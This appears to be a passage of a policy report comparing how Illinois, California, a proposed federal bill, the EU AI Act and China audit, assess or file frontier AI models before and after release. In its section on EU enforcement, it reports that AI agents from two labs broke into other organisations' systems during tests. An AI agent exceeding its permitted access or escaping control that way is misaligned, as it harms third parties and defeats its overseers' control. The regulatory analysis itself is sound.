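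The bill does not define "substantially" either. Suppose the company behind an invented chatbot, Wren, promises in its framework that a safety committee will approve every risk assessment before release. The auditor checks 12 releases and finds that 11 were approved on time and one was approved four days after launch. One auditor might pass the company because 11 of the 12 approvals were on time, and list the late one as a deviation. Another might fail the company if the late approval was for its most dangerous model.

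The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If Wren's makers set their threshold for dangerous hacking skill so high that no model will reach it for years, they can comply fully while taking few precautions.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe and justify the cuts. Officials can request the report, but the clause that lets them do so also allows redactions, so the attorney general might receive a copy without the passage that would have justified a lawsuit.

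A company that skips the audit, publishes false statements about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. National Law Review reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law. The first penalty is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit could cost at least as much as that penalty, so hiring a thorough auditor might not save a company any money. The law does not penalise a bad report itself, but the attorney general could use one as evidence that the company broke its framework.

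### Why an annual audit does not approve a model

Suppose that in March 2028 an auditor finishes her report on the company that makes Wren. The company releases Wren 2 in April and Wren 3 in September. The next auditor starts in early 2029 and discovers that the company skipped a promised test of Wren 3, which has been on sale for months.

Illinois requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the release of each new or substantially modified model. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can put all this in its system card and publish it at launch. Nobody has to approve the report, and the clause allows the company to report that no outsiders were involved. By contrast, a missing test can delay the sale of a medical device under FDA review.

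Illinois has one formal precondition. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, offices, certain owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the framework and audit duties begin a year after the filing requirement.

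An annual audit can still find things a test of one model would miss. By comparing several releases, an auditor might notice that the company gave testers four weeks for the first model and four days for the latest, or that managers overruled the safety team whenever a competitor was about to launch. The auditor can also check how the company used models it never released.

### What developers publish in California and New York

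California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, was the model for the Illinois law. It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Mondaq, all three states require safety frameworks, transparency reports on models, incident reports and whistleblower protections. The main duties are similar enough for a company to run a single compliance programme for all three.

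Before a release, a developer therefore needs a current framework and a transparency report, but doesn't need an outsider's permission. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, whereas California has allowed 15 days.

Summaries of New York's RAISE Act conflict on whether it requires an independent audit, but the better evidence is that it does not. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring one, and Mondaq's comparison of the three laws reaches the same conclusion. Both comparisons date from after New York enacted its law. Summaries that mention an audit may describe an earlier version of the bill.

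### How California regulates auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, argues that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Despite the article's title, neither law requires developers to be audited.

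California's AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. A covered audit is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor who checks whether a company follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably have to register, but a red-teamer who only tries to make a model write malware probably would not.

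To register, auditors describe their services, list the California laws they audit against and provide a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Mondaq lists what each report must include:

- its scope, objectives, results and limitations, with supporting documentation
- whether the company followed its own internal safety standards
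- how the company should fix any deficiencies
- a signed and dated statement of compliance with the auditing law.

The rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors cannot take a job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they cannot review their own earlier work. An auditing firm cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months.

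The bill's limits on auditors' future jobs weakened as it progressed. According to the official digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The digest of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could apparently apply as soon as the audit ends.

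Members of the public can report misconduct by auditors. The Government Operations Agency, which runs the register, can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

### Independent verification organisations and lawsuits

The other law, SB 813, lets auditors apply to become independent verification organisations (IVOs), a voluntary designation by which the state recognises their expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. The agency will write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example if it lied in its application or let its cybersecurity lapse.

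The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or have an audit before releasing a model. The main incentive to do so is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

This is much weaker than a liability shield, which would block some claims outright. Mondaq suggests that courts may count an audit in a company's favour, but concedes that the phrase is unclear. An audit could also hurt the company. Suppose an auditor warned Wren's makers that one of their monitors was easy to switch off, they ignored her, and an attacker later switched it off and emptied a hospital's bank account. The hospital's lawyers could use her report as evidence that the company had been warned. A cautious company might respond to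 that risk by fixing the monitor, or by not commissioning another audit.

### The September order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish the requirements for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 required. The order also brought forward the deadline for the auditor register. Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the register's new deadline, but the later date fits better with its statement that the order moved some deadlines by about a year.

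The order also convened four experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they were to consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies and requiring an emergency shut-off for models.

The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, would replace much of California's voluntary approach. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Auditors would need a licence, which the state could revoke. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that California should consider having officials assign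 auditors to companies, and should cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

California's proposal would give regulators the auditors' findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. This would avoid the Illinois problem of officials reading an incomplete report. State officials could also order a company to shut down a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, although the company could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

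None of this is binding without legislation. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it before he left office. Lawmakers were due back in Sacramento on 7 December. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

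### The federal FRONTIER Act bill

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would introduce audits nationwide. The text dated 22 July repeats much of the Illinois audit clause almost word for word and adds a right of access to the developer's staff and systems. It also requires continuing assessment of the largest companies by a federally licensed IVO.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
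|---|---|---|---|
| Size of developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| Main question | Did the company substantially comply with its safety duties? | Did it substantially comply with its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |
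| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
| Maximum penalty for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

An independent verification organization (IVO) has a harder question to answer than an auditor. If a developer set an absurdly high threshold for dangerous hacking, the IVO would have to report it, but an auditor could let it pass.

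The bill defines protection as adequate if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition could permit a very dangerous model if its expected benefits were large enough. Two competent IVOs might also disagree completely about how many future cures would justify a small chance of an epidemic.

The IVO would send its report to a Commerce Department official and the company at the same time, so the company could not edit it first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to judge the plan. If the IVO decided that new information made an earlier conclusion invalid, it would have to report that within seven days. This deals with outdated audits better than waiting for next year's report.

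An IVO could not block a release, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. This would give the government an explicit power to stop a model, which it lacked in June 2026, when it used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5.

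People harmed by a model could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. This is a weak point, because the main risk to a careless IVO would be losing its licence. Still, few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since one missed danger could bankrupt them.

### Its prospects and effect on state law

The bill had not become law when Newsom released his recommendations in November. If Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

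It would let state attorneys general opt in to receive companies' reports and sue for penalties, but they could not start a case while the federal government was suing the same company over the same violation. The protection for IVOs would also limit claims under state law. Whether Illinois could keep enforcing its own audit requirement would depend on the wording Congress passed.

If the federal government adopts rules on incident reporting and audits that are at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, the state's emergency management agency can let developers follow the federal rules instead. A developer that chose to do so and then broke the federal rules would also violate Illinois law.

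OpenAI supports parts of this programme. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed SB 315 as "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", and in September the company called for mandatory national rules. Having endorsed the Illinois audit, it would find it awkward to oppose a nearly identical federal one. But its endorsement of SB 315 does not cover licensed IVOs that judge whether its safeguards are adequate, or an official who could suspend its training runs. Either would restrict the company far more than an annual report on whether it kept its promises.

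### Minimum effort or opting out

A compulsory audit can lead a company to make weaker commitments. Suppose Wren's framework promises outside testers at least 20 business days with every new model. If they get 18, the auditor may report a deviation, and the company could face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Its lawyers will probably suggest promising "an appropriate period" next time. That promise is almost impossible to break, so the company would get a better audit result even though testers might have less time.

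Illinois lets a company make material changes to its framework, but the company must take the somewhat embarrassing step of publishing and justifying them within 30 days. New York City's bias audits of hiring software also show the risk of minimal compliance, since some produced the required report without telling applicants much about the tool.

Voluntary audits can miss the riskiest developers. If four of six developers are careful and two are careless, the careful ones might hire auditors and publish good results while the careless ones decline. Every published audit would then be reassuring, even though nobody had examined the two companies most likely to cause a disaster.

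Supporters of voluntary audits can argue that customers and insurers will notice which developers haven't been audited. Once most developers have good reports, refusing an audit suggests that a company expects to do badly, so even a mediocre company has a reason to accept one. This pressure could work well for faults that hurt the customer. It is much weaker for an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid, because most of the victims would never have been the developer's customers. People choosing a free chatbot are also unlikely to ask who audited it.

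For catastrophic risks, companies opting out of audits seems a worse problem than companies making the minimum effort, because one careless company could do enormous harm even if all its competitors had excellent audits. Lawmakers can also address minimum effort. The FRONTIER Act would have officials set minimum requirements for frameworks, and California's experts suggest letting the state choose the auditor. A purely voluntary scheme has no comparable remedy for a company that refuses to be audited.

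A legal minimum does not stop companies from doing more. Two months after Illinois passed its law, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. This is only weak evidence that companies will keep doing voluntary work once audits are compulsory, because the Illinois audit requirement had not yet taken effect and the summer's security incidents had given both companies other reasons to act.

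### What will remain unknown until Illinois companies publish audits

The Illinois bill sets a date from which companies must hire auditors but no deadline for the auditors to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Until then, nobody can know how strictly auditors will interpret "substantially complied", how much companies will redact, or whether the attorney general will act on a bad report. There may also be too few qualified auditors without financial ties to the developers.

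Companies' frameworks will provide some evidence sooner. If firm promises become vague during 2027, that would support the concern that companies will do only the minimum. Clean audit reports alone would be hard to interpret, because they could reflect either a well-run company or a lenient auditor. A report would be much better evidence that the law was working if it described a serious failure in enough detail for outsiders to check whether the company had fixed it.

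## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires outside approval before sale for only a small group of AI systems. None of the American state laws requires such approval for any system.

The Act sets different rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or identifies faces in a crowd. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which is meant to show that the product meets the Act's requirements. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for severe risks, but they don't need a certificate.

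Providers (the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market) assess their own high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list. In those seven areas, which include hiring, the Act does not offer an outside assessment as an alternative.

### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that existing EU product law subjects to an outside safety check, such as a medical device or a lift, or if it is a safety component of such a product. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections.

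A provider may decide that its system falls within one of these areas but poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts files for a person to read. The provider must register the system and write down its reasons before sale, and the authorities can ask to see them. New York City's hiring law has no such rule. The EU exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most software that ranks applicants does not qualify.

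### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells Linnet, a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants. The company has to start with risk management, listing the ways Linnet could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights in normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If its testers find that Linnet marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which hurts mothers and people who have been ill, the company changes the model and tests it again against a limit set in advance. It also expects some employers to reject everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs, so it redesigns the screen so that recruiters can more easily question the ranking.

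The company then completes the technical documentation, which describes Linnet's design, training data, test results and known limits. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

For the conformity assessment, Linnet's maker follows Annex 6 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines the documentation to see whether Linnet does too. It also checks that it developed Linnet as the documentation describes.

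If the company is satisfied, it signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for Linnet's compliance. It adds the CE marking, also used on toys and kettles, and registers Linnet in an EU database, after which it can start selling. The first employer to buy Linnet sees the CE marking, but nobody outside the company has examined the program.

New York would require an independent auditor to calculate Linnet's impact ratios, but would not require anyone to check whether its training data were suitable or whether a recruiter could overrule it. The EU requires both of these checks but lets the company do them itself.

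A substantial modification to Linnet would require a new assessment. If Linnet keeps learning after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA takes a similar approach to medical devices by accepting change control plans.

### A remote biometric identification system

Kestrel, another invented system, compares the faces of people entering a football stadium with photographs of banned fans. It falls under biometrics, the only area of Annex III in which the Act can require a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

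Whether Kestrel needs a notified body depends on technical standards. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the rule, the maker can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied either harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. The maker must use a notified body if neither exists or if it has applied a standard only in part. If the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

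Suppose no suitable standard exists, so Kestrel's maker hires a notified body. The maker claims one false match per million comparisons. Kestrel compares each of 40,000 fans with each of 200 banned people, which makes 8 million comparisons per game, so it would wrongly flag about eight fans per game even if the claim were true. The assessor notices that most of the test photographs show white men and doubts that the figure holds for everyone else.

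Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with recent changes marked, sets out the assessor's powers. The notified body can examine the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the maker's tests, it must run its own. It can also get access to the trained model if other ways of checking have failed. If Kestrel fails because of its training data, the maker has to retrain it before applying again. Without a certificate, the maker cannot lawfully sell Kestrel in the EU.

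This gives the notified body more power than any of the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. However, a certificate would not settle whether a stadium may lawfully scan its visitors' faces, which depends on data protection law. The requirement for outside review may also be temporary. Once harmonised standards cover everything the Act requires, a maker that follows them in full can assess itself, so a system that identifies people in a crowd could be sold without outside review.

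The rules for the different kinds of high-risk system are:

| System | Who does the assessment |
|---|---|
| Annex III systems outside biometrics, including hiring, education and credit | The provider |
| Biometric system that fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system without applicable standards or specifications, or that applies them only in part | A notified body |
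| The same kind of biometric system, for police, immigration or asylum authorities | The market surveillance authority, which normally polices products already on sale |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and similar products | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A manufacturer in the last group does not need an outside assessor merely because its product contains high-risk AI. If the law on the product lets manufacturers that follow harmonised standards skip outside assessment, they can still do so, provided they also apply standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system.

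Providers normally choose their notified body, which tempts them to look for a lenient one, as in other audits. A 2026 amendment removes that choice in a few cases. If a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for any compulsory outside assessment. The Commission assigns the notified body, and the company pays the fee.

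### The new dates and the shortage of assessors

Neither Linnet nor Kestrel has to go through these steps yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules a few days before many of them were due to apply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The rules begin for Annex III systems, including Linnet and Kestrel (previously 2 August 2026) |
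| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | The rules begin for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, except for those used by public authorities. If Linnet's maker lawfully sells one copy on 1 December 2027, it can sell a thousand identical copies the following year without any assessment. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption is probably less useful to a software company that updates its product every month, although the company could avoid changes large enough to end it.

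The European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities and assessment systems. The Omnibus directs the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time" but sets no date for the standards and no target for the number of notified bodies.

The AI Act tries to increase the capacity to assess AI systems. A body that already checks medical devices or other products can apply once for designation under both the AI Act and the relevant product law, if the product law has such a procedure. Until January 2028, these bodies can assess AI in the products they already handle if an authority has checked their independence and competence.

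This won't help Kestrel's maker, because no older product law covers remote biometric identification. The maker will need a body with a new designation, and a body's experience inspecting other products, such as lifts, will not be enough. The Omnibus lists a code for each kind of system that a body may assess, and Kestrel's assessor would need the codes for remote biometric identification and for AI that processes images and video.

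The Omnibus also reduces the number of systems that need assessment. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery moves to its own safety law, which must include equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

### Whether self-assessment is too weak

It is easy to argue against self-assessment for Linnet. Its maker wants to sell it, and the employers who buy it may not notice or care if it is unfair. A rejected applicant will probably never find out what it did. The maker's experience offers little protection either, since the FDA's holds on radiology software suggest that even experienced companies often submit inadequate evidence. Under self-assessment, those companies might have sold their products on that evidence.

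Supporters of self-assessment reply that there are too few outside reviewers to check every system. In a hypothetical case where 3,000 high-risk systems needed review and 30 notified bodies could each review 20 a year, clearing the queue would take five years, and some systems would be obsolete before they were reviewed. The shortage is already evident, because the EU had to postpone rules that require notified bodies for only a minority of uses.

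Self-assessment also has legal consequences. The authorities can demand Linnet's documentation and fine its maker for breaking the rules, and a false declaration is easier to punish than a vague promise. But enforcement depends on someone reading the documentation carefully, and New York City's regulator missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found at the same companies.

Limited capacity for outside review is a good reason not to require it for every system in 2027, but a much weaker reason to exempt all hiring tools. Capacity also depends on demand, because few organisations will train assessors for work that the law does not require. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III systems through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In deciding, it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough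 resources.

It could start with the uses in which people are least able to detect harm, or authorities could inspect a random sample of new systems. If they inspected 5%, a company that released ten would have about a 40% chance of at least one inspection (1 − 0.95^10). Authorities could draw the sample from the EU database, while New York's regulator has no such list.

### Duties for general-purpose models

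The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not involve notified bodies, CE marking or certificates. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities advanced enough to threaten public safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add others.

The developer must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

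It is less clear whether the testers must be outsiders. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. But the Act's text requires developers to document "internal and/or external adversarial testing", so a developer could argue that its own red team is enough. A voluntary code contains the firmer requirement to use external testers.

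### When the Code requires external evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

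Developers that sign this chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists two exceptions. A developer does not need external evaluators if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

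The comparison with an existing model resembles the FDA's use of predicates, but the Code guards against a series of small increases in danger. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. If the makers of the chatbot Wren released a cheaper version that was slightly worse at everything, they could probably skip the external evaluation. If the new version were better at hacking, they would need outside evaluators for that risk.

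The exception for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators is easier to abuse, since such evaluators are scarce. The developer must look early, for example by publishing an open call. If it finds none, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it makes that decision itself.

Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are testing for and experience evaluating models, and they must follow security and confidentiality rules. A biologist with no knowledge of language models would not qualify alone, but a team that included her might.

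In return, the developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. Access may include the model's chain of thought, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safety measures. These are only examples, so a developer could offer less and argue that it was adequate for the risk.

The European Commission text suggests that 20 business days or more is enough for most evaluations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, yet some outside evaluators of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. This doesn't prove that either company broke the Code, because the 20-day figure is only indicative and other evaluators may have had longer.

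Under the Code, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and evaluators cannot veto that decision. The developer then explains its reasoning to the AI Office in a report on the model.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The list contains none of the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

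Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). He has a point about external evaluators, since the Act allows internal testing. A defender of the Code could reply that the Act also requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and that testing done only by the developer's staff may not meet that standard for a dangerous model.

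Meta's refusal to sign the Code doesn't exempt it from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance by other means. The developer might, for example, compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain why each difference leaves people equally safe. If it used no external evaluators, it would have to show that its internal testing was good enough.

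Signing a code of practice isn't proof of compliance. The Omnibus confirms that codes of practice, unlike harmonised standards, do not create a presumption of conformity. The practical advantage of signing is that a developer knows which measures the Commission expects.

### The Commission's powers over models

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce any of these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model. It can also evaluate the model itself if the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, developers do not have to wait for an evaluation before launching.

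The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, far more than the penalty for violating the Illinois audit law.

The AI Office has separate powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Under the Omnibus, it can order access to these systems, question staff and inspect premises, but only premises in the EU. For some failures to cooperate, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

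These powers make the Commission a stronger reviewer than the British and American testing institutes. But unlike the FDA, it normally has to find a problem before it can keep a product off the market.

### What the Commission had done by December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In some requests, the Office asked leading developers about security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

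The Commission next looked into the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the inquiry in mid-October. On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

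Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, a regulator that relies on their reports will miss some incidents even when the companies are honest.

The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on 4 December, cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then it had announced no fines or model restrictions.

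A formal case would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the incidents took place during tests. But it also requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to do so.

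The Commission's case would be stronger for a model that was already on sale when the incident occurred, because the developer had duties for that model by then. For an unreleased model, the developer could argue that those duties had not yet begun. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would have little power over some of the most dangerous testing, even though the duty to assess risks from development seems to have been written to cover such testing.

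## China's security assessment and filing before public launch

Chinese companies can assess their own chatbots, as the makers of most high-risk systems can under the EU's AI Act, but they have to send the report to the authorities and complete a filing before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the process and publishes the completed filings.

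### Which services must file

China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. An organisation that only develops generative AI, or uses it internally, is exempt. A bank could use an unfiled model to summarise its own contracts, but the rules would apply if it offered the model to the public as a chatbot.

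The duty to file applies only to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which the Measures do not define. A general chatbot with millions of users is an obvious case, but the maker of a tool that repairs old family photographs might argue that the tool is exempt. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

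The Measures mention only a security assessment and an algorithm filing, but the CAC also runs a filing system under them for generative AI services. The algorithm filing follows separate rules written for recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video. Mondaq's *当AI成为“陪伴者”*, a guide for companies, lists the algorithm and service filings separately, so the company behind a new chatbot may need both.

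Applications that call a model already on file go through another procedure, called registration. A travel company that adds such a model to its app, for example, registers with the local cyberspace office and does not need a national filing.

### From self-assessment to filing number

A Chinese company that has built a chatbot on its own model can carry out the security assessment itself or hire a third party. The procedure comes from TC260-003, a technical document that a national standards committee released in February 2024 and CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025.

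The company collects test questions, runs them through Siskin and examines Siskin's training data. It marks each provision of TC260-003 as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. Siskin can fail some provisions and still receive the overall result "partially met". The company must then explain each failure and either show that another measure works equally well or describe how it plans to fix the problem.

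If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of the legal part of the assessment must all sign the report. A false result could therefore be traced to named people, which is not possible with many system cards.

The company applies through its local cyberspace office and completes the filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Once Siskin is available, the company has to display the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page. The CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), counts the services that completed filing but not those that failed, so outsiders cannot use it to work out how strict the review is.

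The Interim Measures do not require officials to test Siskin before accepting the filing, but they let the authorities inspect it and require the company to explain the chatbot's training data and algorithms and provide technical help. Officials could also repeat the company's tests, because the national standard describes them step by step. An examiner would read the records, question the chatbot and interview staff.

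### The tests in the national standard

The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and answers. Eight are violations of what it calls "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are types of discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, infringements of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

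The company has to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types and update it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each type in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other types. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that Siskin should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer.

The sample sizes and pass marks below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET's translation of the standard. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for a result exactly at the pass mark, assuming a random sample from a very large set.

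| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 96% free of illegal or unhealthy content | 0.6 points |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks | 1.9 points |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 2.5 points |
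| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 2.5 points |

The company must also check at least 10% of the training data with keywords or classifiers, and 98% of that sample must be clean. Before and after collecting data from a source, it should reject the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy.

A model that refused every question would pass the first refusal test but fail the second, which checks that it answers questions it should. Some of these questions are about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass both tests by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

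Most of these numbers also appear in TC260-003. The new standard moved the test methods into an appendix labelled "for reference" but kept the 90% pass mark in the main text. TC260-003 also called for measures such as suspending the service for anyone who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, while the new standard lets the company choose the limit.

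### What a 90% pass means

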